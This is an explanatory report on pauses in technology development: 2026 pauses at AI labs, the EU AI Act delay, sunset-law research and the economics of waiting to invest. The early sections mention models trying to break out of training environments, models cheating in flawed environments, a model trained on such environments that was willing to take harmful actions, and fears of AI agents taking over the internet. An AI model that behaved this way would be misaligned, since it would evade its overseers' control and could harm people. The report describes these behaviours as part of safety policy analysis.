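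By the time of the announcement, most of the reinforcement learning had resumed. Anthropic had built an automatic detector for attempts by a model to break out of its environment and installed a version in the higher-risk environments. Some environments stayed paused until staff could review them by hand, and others until an improved detector was ready. The cybersecurity tests restarted with stronger isolation, live monitoring and safety practices for the outside testers.

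Anthropic decided for itself when to resume, relying mostly on its own evidence. It planned to work with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, on an independent review of the incidents, but restarted most of the training before that review was complete.

Anthropic's own checks had failed to catch problems before. It was creating training environments faster than it could inspect them, so in April it froze all changes to them for about a month. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults and reinstated them only after they were fixed. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use for longer.

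An experiment suggests that these repairs were worth the time. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which models had cheated or could cheat. In simulations, that model was willing to take harmful actions to complete its task. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. The company doesn't think flawed environments are the only cause of such behaviour, but the result supports pausing risky environments for inspection, even while other training continues.

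Anthropic also used a stricter kind of internal pause that spring. It stopped developing most new product features and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Each team had to meet "strict exit criteria" before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic did not publish the criteria, but it did set them before deciding whether teams could return.

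### Demands for predictable limits

Both companies announced their summer pauses after the main part of each had ended, so nobody outside could check what had stopped or compare the restart with an earlier promise. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step, but that he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of companies deciding case by case to slow down. He also said that serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing.

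Roon, a pseudonymous commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI, welcomed the pauses but wanted the next one to come before an accident. Anthropic called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" across the industry as soon as possible.

On 12 September Amodei published his own plan. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because models were increasingly helping to build their successors. The second is that he feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of AI agents as badly behaved as those in OpenAI's July incident, but more capable, could take over the entire internet.

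Amodei thinks the 2023 call for a pause made little sense because researchers could not have done much with the time. The models of the day could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way, so he compares studying their risks to learning human psychology from bacteria. Current models do both, and he believes another year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the danger. Some participants in the 2023 debate made a similar argument for saving a pause until models were more advanced.

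Amodei's plan has three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, democratic governments and companies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and the United States would seek coordination with China. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Amodei considers that step the key to checking any promise to slow down. It also partly addresses Adler's complaint, because an evaluator inside the company can see whether a training run has started even if the public can't.

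### The delay announced on 30 November

Anthropic announced its next pause while it was still under way. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) disclosed that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment. (The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who stole them could run the model.) According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), no incident had caused the delay.

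Anthropic still sells its existing models, including two it released on 9 November. It is also continuing smaller-scale research and development, which Amodei expects to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running trained models) to alignment and security. It is now moving more than 100 others, who include several of its most senior leaders in developing new capabilities, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. These moves may slow the company for longer than the delay itself, because the staff moved first are to stay in their new work indefinitely.

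Anthropic's training delay will last at least six weeks. Rojas reports that the company will extend it if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, likewise reports that it would postpone the run further if needed. Parekh says only that the delay *could* be extended.

Neither Amodei's announcement of the delay nor these reports give a measurable test for ending it. Anthropic wants "a higher standard of alignment and security" than it had in the autumn, but an outsider could not tell in January whether it had reached that standard. As of 3 December, the company had given no start date for the run, Rojas reported. The delay is therefore a conditional pause with a minimum length but no maximum, and the company that wants to train the model also judges whether the condition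 has been met.

Anthropic could have made the January decision easier to check by publishing a list of security work to finish, or by asking its outside evaluators to report whether it had met the standard. Publishing every detail of its security would help attackers, but a list of broad requirements need not. Alignment is harder to specify in advance, because developers can train a model to pass a test they have already named.

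Some readers doubted that the pause was real. One commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining some models and be using the time and computing power for later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that somebody would probably blow the whistle if the company had used its public statement as cover for racing ahead. The staff moves make the delay more credible, since they are costly and hard to explain as part of a normal schedule. Even so, outsiders can't tell from a company's own statement when it would otherwise have begun training.

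### How much six weeks costs

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Anthropic led its closest rival by three months, losing the full six weeks would cut that lead by nearly half. It would cut a six-month lead over Chinese companies by about a quarter.

This seems to conflict with the estimate by Lifland and the AI Futures Project that dangerous capabilities would arrive only two or three days later. Taken literally, that estimate would mean that continued research makes up for more than nine-tenths of the six weeks. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. The two claims are also about different events, since Amodei is concerned with when Anthropic will have its next model, while Lifland's group estimated when AI would become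 dangerous.

The delay could still help, even though the estimate is small. If Anthropic secures the weights before training the model, thieves will have less chance to steal it, even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as early as they would have without the delay. That benefit depends on what the staff finish during the six weeks.

Investors did not seem alarmed by the announcement. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, according to Parekh, who cites Reuters. The price may have risen for other reasons, and a six-week delay might have little effect on a company's value even if it matters a great deal in the race between laboratories.

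The case for a short delay over an indefinite stop depends partly on how much safer Anthropic is than its rivals. Roger Dearnaley, another commenter under StanislavKrym's post, gave the example of a developer who thinks AI has about an 80% chance of going well if they develop it quickly, but only a 60% chance if somebody else does. Stopping alone would be a bad choice for this developer, because the others would carry on and the chance would fall to 60%. The developer would still prefer everyone to slow down together. If both chances were 70%, stopping would lose nothing on this measure. The incidents at Anthropic in July are a reason to wonder how large the gap is.

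Amodei also hopes that Anthropic's example will change what other companies do. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then become more interested in the practices. Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic also encourages others to race towards superintelligence, and that even its safety standards are still far too low. On that view, a rival that copied Anthropic's six-week delay would still be moving much too fast.

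### A wait before each new model helps build the next

Anthropic is also trying a recurring pause. For 14 days after it trains each model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research meant to make future models more capable. Staff may still use it for safety and security work. Parekh reports that Amodei describes this and the company's other voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

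The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then help build still better ones. Amodei describes a wide range of this activity. For example, AI companies have used models for years to write code that filters data. At the far end, a model would build its successor without human intervention or understanding, which he thinks would be dangerous for any company to attempt. The wait gives people some time to study each new model before it contributes to the next.

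Amodei proposes a longer, legally required wait before companies use frontier models with significantly greater capabilities. It would last perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified government agency could extend it substantially. Each wait would be a fixed-term pause. Unless the agency intervened, a company could start using the model on a known date, without anyone first having to show that it was safe.

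The effect of a wait depends mostly on how its length compares with the time between new models. If a company finished a better model every 91 days, a 14-day wait would leave its researchers 77 days to use each one before the next was ready. A 60-day wait would leave 31 days. With a 90-day wait, they would have only one day, so they would almost always be working with the previous generation. They could still make progress with the older model, so a wait doesn't add its full length to every round of development.

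The AI Futures Project used its own model of AI progress to estimate the effects. The table gives the medians that Lifland reports.

| Measure | Main assumption | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Other research continues | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait | In use throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research; about 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
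| 60- to 90-day wait | In force from January 2027 for every incremental improvement | About 2 months to full automation of AI research; 3.5 to 5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work |

Lifland stresses that the estimates for the legal wait are highly uncertain, and they also depend on what each rule covers. Lifland calls it generous to assume that the legal wait would cover every incremental improvement, because Amodei would apply it only to models with significantly greater capabilities. A company might avoid the wait by making many improvements that are each too small to count. Congress would also have to pass the law almost immediately for it to take effect in January 2027. The real delay would probably be shorter than two months.

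The estimate for the 14-day wait likewise assumes that the wait stays in use throughout the period of rapid progress, but Anthropic has not promised to keep it that long. Lifland still welcomes the experiment, partly because it gives a company practice at this kind of pause. He recommends a longer legally required wait than Amodei does.

Amodei's proposed law would also require a company to assess the risks each time it began training a new frontier model, and would let the government block the training if the danger to the public was unacceptable. Under such a law, Anthropic could not decide alone whether to begin pretraining in January. Officials would still have to make contested judgements, because there is no settled way to measure the risk. Lifland sees many problems with giving them this power but prefers it to trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own work.

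## Why end dates lead to extension or lapse

A pause usually reaches its first end date before anyone has finished the work it was meant to allow. The table compares the main pauses that took effect. It includes those with no end date, because officials or companies often had a target date in mind.

| Pause | First end date | What was to be ready | Ready by then? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
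| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | None; meeting planned for early 1975 | Assessment of the hazards, or ways to contain them | Partly | Precautions agreed in 1975; federal guidelines in 1976 |
| Cambridge, Massachusetts, 1976 | October 1976 | Citizens' recommendation | No | Extended once; ordinance in February 1977 |
| California, nuclear plants, 1976 | None | Federally approved waste disposal | No | Still in force |
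| Switzerland, modified crops, 2005 | November 2010 | Research on risks and benefits | No | Extended five times, to the end of 2030 |
| Peru, modified crops, 2011 | December 2021 | Crop surveys, laboratories, trained regulators | Partly | Extended to the end of 2035 |
| US gain-of-function funding, 2014 | None; target of under a year | Funding policy | No | Ended in December 2017 |
| US gain-of-function research, 2025 | None; policy due in September 2025 | Replacement policy | No | Policy in July 2026; projects still paused that September |
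| California, police body cameras, 2020 | 1 January 2023 | Evidence on whether the software had improved | Inconclusive | Lapsed |
| Amazon, police use of Rekognition, 2020 | June 2021 | Federal rules | No | Extended until further notice |
| New York, mining permits, 2022 | November 2024 | Environmental study | No | Lapsed |
| British Columbia, mining connections, 2022 | June 2024 | Permanent policy | No | Extended once; permanent ban announced in 2025 |
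| Manitoba, mining connections, 2022 | April 2024 | Long-term solution | No | Extended to April 2026 |
| DeKalb County, data centres, 2025 | Autumn 2025 | Zoning rules | No | Extended four times, to March 2027 |
| OpenAI, reinforcement learning, 2026 | None announced | Safer research systems | Mostly | Most work resumed after two weeks |
| Anthropic, next pretraining run, 2026 | None; January 2027 at the earliest | Better security and alignment | Too early to tell | Under way in early December 2026 |

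Nine of these pauses had a fixed end date, and in all nine some of the work was unfinished when the time came to decide. Governments or companies extended seven, and the other two lapsed. These are well-documented cases, not a random sample, so the proportions prove little. But the work was late in pauses with first terms of anywhere from about three months to ten years, so a longer first term evidently doesn't solve the problem.

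New York and Manitoba were both unprepared in 2024, but New York's halt lapsed while Manitoba's continued, so late work doesn't explain the difference. Manitoba's continued partly because its government could grant more time without a new law. The outcome also depends on what each side expects to get if the pause lapses.

### How the fallback shapes the next rule

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models local votes on public spending. An official, such as a school superintendent, proposes a budget that residents can only accept or reject. If they reject it, spending reverts to a fallback level set by law. Romer and Rosenthal call the official the agenda setter because the official alone decides what to propose. The worse the fallback is for voters, the more the agenda setter can get them to accept.

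The same reasoning applies to the rule that replaces a pause. Suppose a rule's strictness runs from 0 (no rule) to 10 (a complete ban). The deciding voter, whose vote gives one side its majority, prefers 4 and judges every other rule by its distance from 4. A drafter who prefers 9 makes one proposal.

If the pause lapses to 0, rejecting the proposal leaves the voter 4 points away from what they want. A rule of 8 is also 4 points away, so the voter will accept anything up to 8. (Romer and Rosenthal assume that an indifferent voter votes yes.) The drafter proposes 8 and gets it, although the voter wanted a rule half as strict.

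Now suppose that a rule of 6 continues if the voter rejects the proposal. That rule is only 2 points from the voter's preference, so the voter will accept nothing stricter. The drafter wants a stricter rule but can't get one, so the rule stays at 6.

A drafter who prefers 1 gets different results. If the pause lapses to 0, the drafter proposes 1, and the voter accepts because 1 is closer to 4 than 0 is. If a rule of 6 continues, the drafter proposes 2, the loosest rule the voter will accept.

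Many pauses are complete bans, with a strictness of 10. If such a pause continues by default, it is 6 points from the voter's preference. The voter would then accept any rule on the scale, so either drafter gets exactly what they want.

| If the voter rejects the proposal | Rules the voter accepts | Result if the drafter prefers 9 | Result if the drafter prefers 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause lapses to 0 | 0 to 8 | 8 | 1 |
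| Rule of 6 continues | 2 to 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Complete ban of 10 continues | 0 to 10 | 9 | 1 |

If someone who wants strict rules controls the drafting, an end date can lead to a stricter rule than letting a moderate rule continue would. Romer and Rosenthal found a similar paradox in local budgets. Most voters may be better off if officials can levy some tax without their approval, because the officials can then no longer threaten them with no service at all.

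The fallback may have little to do with present needs. In Oregon, school boards needed voters' approval to spend more than an amount based on their district's 1916 spending, raised by 6% a year. By 1978 this limit was about 37 times the base figure, regardless of how many children the district had to teach.

The model fits DeKalb County fairly well. Commissioners could keep data centres out by extending the moratorium, so they had little reason to accept a draft they disliked. It fits California less well. After the body camera ban lapsed, few limits on police use remained, so a modest new rule should have looked attractive. The Assembly passed one, but it died in a Senate committee.

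Romer and Rosenthal list several simplifications that help explain the difference. Their model has a single vote, nobody trades votes or builds coalitions, and the agenda setter knows what every voter wants. A real legislature has committees that can block a bill and rivals who can offer amendments. For pauses, the most important omission is a third choice that the voter usually has, which is to extend the pause and hope for a better proposal.

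### The price of one more extension

Extending a pause can be sensible each time and still be a mistake overall. Suppose the same voter, who prefers a strictness of 4, cares about the next ten years and loses one point a year for each point of distance from 4. If they accept a rule of 8 now, they lose 4 points a year, or 40 in total. If they extend a complete ban for a year and a rule of 4 is ready by then, they lose only 6 points, so they extend.

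A year later the better rule is not ready, but the drafters again expect to need only one more year. The voter now compares a loss of 36 with a loss of 6 and extends again. If this kept happening, the voter would extend nine times and then accept the rule of 8 for the last year, losing 58 points in total, compared with 40 for accepting the rule at the start. The voter would have calculated correctly each time, but from the same wrong forecast.

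DeKalb's extensions partly fit this pattern. Each was fairly short, so if a commissioner objected to one, colleagues could ask why the county should not wait a little longer.

Deadlines are missed partly because nobody seriously estimates how long the work will take, as with the Swiss deadline for a draft law on gene editing. The historian C. Northcote Parkinson also joked that work expands to fill the time available. A department with two years to write a rule has little reason to finish in one, and any late surprise then pushes it past the deadline.

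Most of these projects were months or years late, though, whereas Parkinson's joke implies that people will finish just in time. A likely reason is that the people doing the work have little to lose by missing the date. New York's regulator lost nothing obvious by publishing its draft study late. OpenAI's engineers and the biologists at Asilomar had more reason to hurry because their own research was on hold, and their pauses were among the shortest in the table.

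Each renewal also invites lobbying. Gersen points out that temporary laws affect how easily well-organized groups can seek favours from legislators, and how easily legislators can demand something in return. A legislator who permanently settles the matter loses the chance to make such demands. Groups that gain from a halt, such as Manitoba's existing miners, have a reason to lobby. None of the cases in the table offers clear evidence that a legislator prolonged a pause to keep lobbyists coming back, so this is at most a plausible contributing cause.

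### Research on temporary laws

Some temporary laws lapsed while others due to expire around the same time were renewed. Gersen contrasts the American assault weapons ban, which lapsed, with the USA PATRIOT Act, the counterterrorism law passed after the attacks of September 2001. Congress renewed that law for three months in late 2005, then renewed most of its provisions in March 2006. The short renewal gave legislators more time to argue over the longer one.

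According to *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation*, renewal of a temporary law depends on the underlying permanent policy rather than on the temporary policy itself. When a temporary law expires, older rules usually take effect. Legislators who accept those rules can let the law lapse even if it has worked well, while those who find them unacceptable will vote to renew even a disappointing law.

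This helps explain why Switzerland and California differed. Many Swiss legislators thought it unacceptable to let the moratorium lapse before the detailed rules were ready. Enough California senators could accept a return to the rules from before the body camera ban.

The article also suggests that researchers can predict how newcomers to Congress will vote on renewal from their colleagues' earlier votes. That works only if views are fairly stable. The renewal of California's ban failed because two earlier supporters of the ban abstained.

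Scholars disagree about whether end dates lead to better decisions. Gersen argues that they give legislators a set time to use new information. Kysar (2011) replies that they do not tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. The pauses in the table partly support both views. Switzerland's research programme reported before the second end date, so parliament could weigh its findings. New York's legislators reached their end date without the study they had ordered.

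End dates may not make a bad policy harder to sustain. Alexander Hamilton thought they would, because supporters would have to win repeatedly and each vote would let opponents warn the public. Gersen finds this plausible but not obvious. Legislators may accept a temporary law more readily than a permanent one, then examine it less closely when it comes up for renewal, so a bad policy could survive a series of easy votes as well as it could survive one hard vote.

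Research on temporary laws offers far more theory than evidence. Bar-Siman-Tov (2017) noted this shortage of evidence in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*, when introducing an empirical study of whether such laws serve as experiments that improve regulation. A common justification for temporary laws is that they let legislators experiment by trying a rule for a few years, learning from the results and then revising it.

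The record in Israel suggests that legislators also use end dates for less principled reasons. *The Legisprudential and Political Functions of Temporary Legislation* finds that the Israeli government often used them to overcome objections to a bill and avoid effective scrutiny by parliament, the press and the courts. Government bills with end dates passed significantly more often than government bills in general, which resembles the pattern Underhill and Ayres cite from the US Congress.

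If legislators add an end date mainly to get a bill passed, nobody may have planned what should happen when it arrives. Legislators limited California's body camera ban to three years as a concession, and the law did not assign anyone to test the software in that time.

### When automatic expiry helps people agree

End dates can also make agreement easier, because nobody has to worry about being stuck with the result. Dziuda and Loeper (2016), in *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo*, modelled negotiations in which each agreement becomes the default for the next round, and found that participants disagree more often than they would if the default were fixed. Participants who are patient enough may never agree, even when they want almost the same thing.

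Suppose, for example, that two legislators must both consent to any change in the rules. When the risk from a technology is high, the cautious legislator gains 3 points from each year of a pause and the bold one gains 1. When the risk is moderate, the cautious legislator gains 1 point a year and the bold one loses 1. The risk is high this year, and both expect it to be moderate for the next three.

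A cautious legislator and a bold legislator would both benefit from a pause this year. But if the pause continues until both agree to end it, the cautious legislator will block its repeal. The bold legislator would gain 1 point and then lose 3, so they vote against it even though they currently favour a pause. If the pause expires after a year, the bold legislator votes for it because they gain 1 point and can refuse to renew it. The cautious legislator then gets 3 points instead of none.

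Automatic expiry works here because the bold legislator objects only to being unable to end the pause later. It would not help if that legislator opposed the pause even this year. The legislator must also believe the pause will end on the stated date. A Swiss legislator who has watched five extensions has good reason to treat the next "temporary" ban as permanent and to bargain on that basis.

The same worry can lead people to reject weak rules after a lapse. Civil liberties groups in California opposed a modest limit on facial recognition, giving up some immediate protection, perhaps because the limit would have made a ban harder to win later.

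### The Internet Tax Freedom Act

The US Congress kept a temporary ban on certain internet taxes going for more than seventeen years before making it permanent. From 1998, the Internet Tax Freedom Act stopped state and local governments from taxing internet access or imposing multiple or discriminatory taxes on online commerce. The Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act* (2016) recounts that Congress originally enacted the ban for three years.

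Congress let the three-year moratorium in the *Internet Tax Freedom Act* (U.S. Congress, 1998) lapse for more than a month before an extension became law on 28 November 2001. It amended the act again in 2004, 2007 and 2014, and by the end of 2015 it had extended the moratorium eight times, according to the Congressional Research Service (2015). Some of these extensions were very short, including a stopgap to 22 December 2015 and the next one, to 1 October 2016.

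The House of Representatives passed a permanent ban in June 2015, but the Senate had not voted on a matching bill by late December. The Tax Adviser (2015) reported that Congress had been debating the issue for almost two decades.

In February 2016 Congress made the tax ban permanent as part of a trade bill, which the Senate passed by 75 votes to 20, as The Tax Adviser reported. President Obama signed it on 24 February. Senators who disliked the ban but wanted the trade measures could not vote on the two separately. The last temporary extension had also been part of a large spending law. Renewing a ban is much easier when the extension is attached to a bill that legislators want to pass anyway.

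Congress also had reason to renew the moratorium because a lapse would have let states and cities add new taxes to people's internet bills, and few members would have wanted the blame for that. States that stood to lose revenue had a reason to object, but Congress had softened their opposition by letting states that were already taxing internet access before October 1998 continue. The permanent law ended this exception after a transition period.

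The World Trade Organization's moratorium on digital customs duties also dated from 1998 and had been renewed many times, but it lapsed in 2026 because renewal required consensus. Congress, by contrast, could outvote opponents of the tax ban. Repeated renewal is therefore weak evidence that a ban is secure, unless the ban could still be renewed if some of its supporters defected.

### Dates, conditions and the cloning debate of 2002

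With a fixed end date, everyone knows when the next decision is due, but the pause may end before the work it was meant to allow is finished. Ending the pause only when that work is done avoids this problem, but anyone who can delay the work can then prolong the pause. If New York's halt on mining permits had lasted until the regulator finished its study, legislators would have had the evidence before deciding, but miners would have been waiting on a regulator with little reason to hurry.

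In *Human Cloning and Human Dignity* (2002), members of the US President's Council on Bioethics disagreed about whether a fixed-term pause would achieve anything. All the members opposed cloning to produce children, but they were divided over cloning for medical research, in which scientists would create an embryo with the genes of an existing person and take cells from it.

Seven members initially favoured allowing this research under regulation, seven wanted a permanent ban, and three wanted a four-year moratorium. The supporters of a ban then joined the three, which gave the moratorium ten votes. One member took no position. PBS NewsHour's *President's Council Rejects Complete Cloning Ban* (2002) reported that the council preferred to publish two recommendations rather than force a "spurious consensus".

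The majority wanted the four years to allow more public debate. Others hoped to use a moratorium to develop new forms of regulation. Members who thought the research wrong in principle lacked the votes for a permanent ban, so they settled for four years. The moratorium's supporters therefore disagreed about whether the research should ever resume, and they would have been on opposite sides again when the four years ended.

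In a personal statement published by the President's Council on Bioethics, one member who supported regulated research called a moratorium to wait for more information "logically flawed." The most immediately promising use of cloning was to grow laboratory tissue from the cells of people with known genetic mutations, so that researchers could study their diseases and test drugs. Scientists could continue to study embryos left over from fertility treatment, but those embryos could not replace cloning for this purpose, and four years of research on them would not show how useful the cloned tissue was.

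This objection is strong against a pause meant to produce scientific evidence, but weaker against a pause for public debate, since people can discuss the moral status of an embryo without doing experiments. A debate has no natural end, though, and four years might have left people as divided as before. Congress did not enact the moratorium, so the council members' competing predictions about what it would achieve were never tested.

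### The delay to the EU's AI Act

When the European Union postponed part of its AI Act, it considered tying the new start to a condition, with latest possible start dates, but chose fixed dates instead. The act's duties for high-risk AI systems had been due to start on 2 August 2026, with another year for AI built into regulated products. High-risk uses include education, employment and critical infrastructure. Postponing these duties is the reverse of pausing a technology, because companies can sell their systems during the delay and the restrictions begin when it ends. Legislators still had to decide what should happen if the preparatory work was late.

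The missing work was mainly technical standards. A company that follows the official standards is presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the act. In May 2023 the European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write them by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a revised one of August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). That October they decided, as an exceptional measure, to skip the final vote on a draft if its consultation went well and deal with the comments in the next version (CEN and CENELEC, 2025).

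In November 2025 the Commission proposed to link the start of the duties to the arrival of this help. The text, reproduced in the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), had three steps:

1. The Commission would decide that enough standards, specifications or guidelines were available.
2. The duties would start six months later for the high-risk uses listed in the act, and twelve months later for AI in regulated products.
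3. If the Commission had not decided in time, the duties would start anyway on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products.

For example, a decision on 1 December 2026 would have started the duties for the listed uses on 1 June 2027, six months before the long-stop date. A decision after 2 June 2027 would not have changed their start date. The condition could therefore only make the duties start earlier, and the long-stop dates limited how much anyone could gain by slowing down the standards.

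In March 2026, the European Parliament voted 569 to 45 for a position that removed the condition and made the long-stop dates fixed, to provide "predictability and legal certainty", according to the Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Member states' governments agreed to the change in negotiations. Parliament gave its final approval in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its *AI Act* (2026).

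The final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postpones the duties by sixteen months for the listed uses, to 2 December 2027, and by twelve months for products, to 2 August 2028. The main reasons it gives are that standards, guidance and the member states' enforcement authorities were late, and that starting on time would have made compliance much more expensive. The law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline for the listed uses, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

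Legislators gave up the chance of an earlier start so that companies would have a date to plan around. They may have lost little by doing so, because by October 2026 the standards bodies had published only the standard on quality management and were still developing the rest.

The length of a delay can also depend on bargaining. The same law gives companies that already sell generative AI systems extra time to start marking content as AI-made. The Commission proposed six months, Parliament wanted three, and the final law allows four.

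Postponing the high-risk duties will still have effects after 2027. If a company has lawfully sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, it may generally keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. The postponement therefore gives companies sixteen more months to bring designs to market under the old rules.

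Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU has only gained time, because the changes are mostly cosmetic and leave the act's excessive demands on high-risk systems in place. The timetable may be a problem even if those demands are reasonable. The new law's preamble calls on the Commission to have the supporting measures ready on time, but the duties no longer depend on them. If the standards are late again, companies will have to comply without them from December 2027, unless the EU passes another postponement.

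## How companies hire and invest before the next rules are known

Companies under a pause, like those waiting for the EU's AI standards, must decide whether to hire, build or go elsewhere before the rules are final. Waiting can be the best choice even when going ahead would be profitable on average.

### The value of waiting

Suppose a plant costs 100 to build and the owner can't resell it. In a year a regulator will publish rules that make it worth either 180, with a 60% chance, or 60, with a 40% chance. If the company builds now, it gains 80 under the good rules and loses 40 under the bad ones, so on average it gains 0.6 × 80 − 0.4 × 40 = 32. (This assumes that the plant earns enough in its first year to make up for a year's interest.)

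If the company waits, it can build under the good rules and do nothing under the bad ones. This gives it a 60% chance of gaining 80 a year from now, which at an interest rate of 10% is worth 0.6 × 80 / 1.1, or about 43.6, today. The company therefore waits, although building now would make a profit on average.

The uncertainty causes the delay. If the company knew the plant would be worth 132, the average of the two outcomes, it would build at once, because building now would gain 32 and building in a year would gain only 32 / 1.1, or about 29.1.

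The value of waiting is what a company gains by putting off a costly, irreversible decision until it knows more. In the example, it is 43.6 − 32, or 11.6. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980; journal version 1983) gives a rule for such decisions. A company should invest now only if delay would cost more than the chance of soon learning that the investment was a mistake, multiplied by the size of the loss. Delay costs the plant's owner about 2.9, because the average gain of 32 arrives a year late. But building now carries a 40% chance of losing 40, and avoiding that is worth about 14.5 today. The value of waiting is the difference, which is again 11.6.

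The company's caution depends heavily on how harsh the rules could be. If the regulator can't finish its rules but credibly promises that they won't reduce the plant's value below 90, building now would gain 0.6 × 80 − 0.4 × 10 = 44 on average, slightly more than waiting. A regulator that is running late might therefore get companies to invest sooner by ruling out the harshest rules. A buyer willing to pay 90 for the plant would have the same effect.

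Even when good rules are likely, waiting is often the better choice. With the original figures, building now makes money on average if the chance of good rules is above one in three, but it beats waiting only if that chance is above about 85%.

In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, Pindyck (1990) compares an opportunity to invest with a financial option. A company that invests gives up the right to decide later, so it should count that right's value as part of the cost. Pindyck and Avinash Dixit later developed the idea in the textbook *Investment under Uncertainty*.

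Waiting isn't always possible. Pindyck's examples are a patent or mineral lease about to expire, and a competitor preparing to enter a market with room for only one firm. The owner of the plant should build now if there is more than about a 27% chance that a rival would take the whole market during the year.

The same reasoning applies to staff, because hiring, training and dismissing people are all expensive. A company may put off hiring until it knows the rules, but it may also keep people it doesn't need during a short pause because replacing them would be hard. As a result, two short pauses in a row can cost an employer more than one long one. Suppose an idle team costs 1 a month to keep and 8 to replace. The company keeps the team through a six-month halt because that costs only 6. If the government then extends the halt by another six months, the company makes the same calculation and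 pays another 6. If it had known that the halt would last a year, it would have let the team go at the start and paid 8 instead of 12.

### Known and unknown decision dates

Stokey (2013), in *Wait-and-See*, models a company that knows when a tax reform will happen but not what the new rate will be. The company has opportunities that rivals can't take, such as sites for new shops, and can save them for later. Stokey shows that the company stops investing for a time before the reform, then uses the saved opportunities in a burst. It stops only briefly if the possible rates are close together, and it keeps investing for a while first if the reform is far off.

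In Stokey's numerical example, the tax rate is 20% and will rise in six months to either 22% or 42%, with roughly equal chances. The company stops investing immediately and lets its equipment wear out for the whole six months. It then invests in a burst under either new rate, and more under the lower one, even though both are worse for it than the old rate. A surge of investment after a pause is therefore weak evidence that companies like the new rules, since they may only be catching up on investment they delayed.

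Stokey also considers a reform whose date is unknown. The company saves up projects only if the decision is likely to come fairly soon, and invests almost as usual if a decision is improbable in any given year. Bernanke likewise concludes that uncertainty that nobody expects to end soon doesn't delay investment.

In the plant example, suppose the regulator has a fixed chance, *h*, of deciding each year. A decision is worth 0.6 × 80 = 48 on average to a company that has waited, and if there is no decision, the company waits another year. With 10% interest, waiting for a decision is worth 48*h* / (0.1 + *h*), while building now still gains 32.

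| Chance of a decision in any given year | Average gain from waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 43.6 | Wait |
| 50% | 40 | Wait |
| 20% | 32 | Either |
| 10% | 24 | Build now |

A company under a pause usually can't build the halted technology where the pause applies, so it can wait, invest somewhere else, or invest in something else. The models suggest that more companies will wait if they believe in the end date, and that more will leave if the pause depends on a condition nobody expects to be met soon, though this is an inference because neither economist studied pauses in technology.

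Bernanke's own example concerns a cartel of energy exporters. Companies can buy either energy-intensive or energy-saving machines. At first they expect the cartel to collapse, so they keep buying energy-intensive ones. As it survives, they become unsure and stop buying. Eventually they decide that the cartel is permanent and buy energy-saving machines all at once. A pause that a government keeps extending could have a similar effect. Companies might wait through the first extension or two, then conclude that the pause is permanent and invest elsewhere.

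### Elections, political risk and wind farms

Elections are a useful test of these models because companies usually know the date but not the result. In a 2012 study of many countries, Julio and Yook found that companies cut investment by an average of 4.8% in national election years. Stokey cites the study as consistent with the model. The fall is much smaller than the complete stop in Stokey's example, probably because most investments don't depend on who wins.

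*Firm-Level Political Risk* (Hassan, Hollander, van Lent and Tahoun, 2019) measured each company's political risk by the share of its calls with investors about its results that was about political risks, using transcripts from US companies. Companies with a higher share hired and invested less, and spent more on lobbying and political donations. Most of the variation in political risk was between individual companies, and industry-wide or national events explained little of it.

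This is a correlation, and executives might talk about politics more when business is bad for other reasons. The researchers partly addressed this by separating uncertainty about politics from bad political news, and the pattern remained. Research on economy-wide uncertainty is less consistent. Stokey lists several studies that found substantial effects and others that found small ones.

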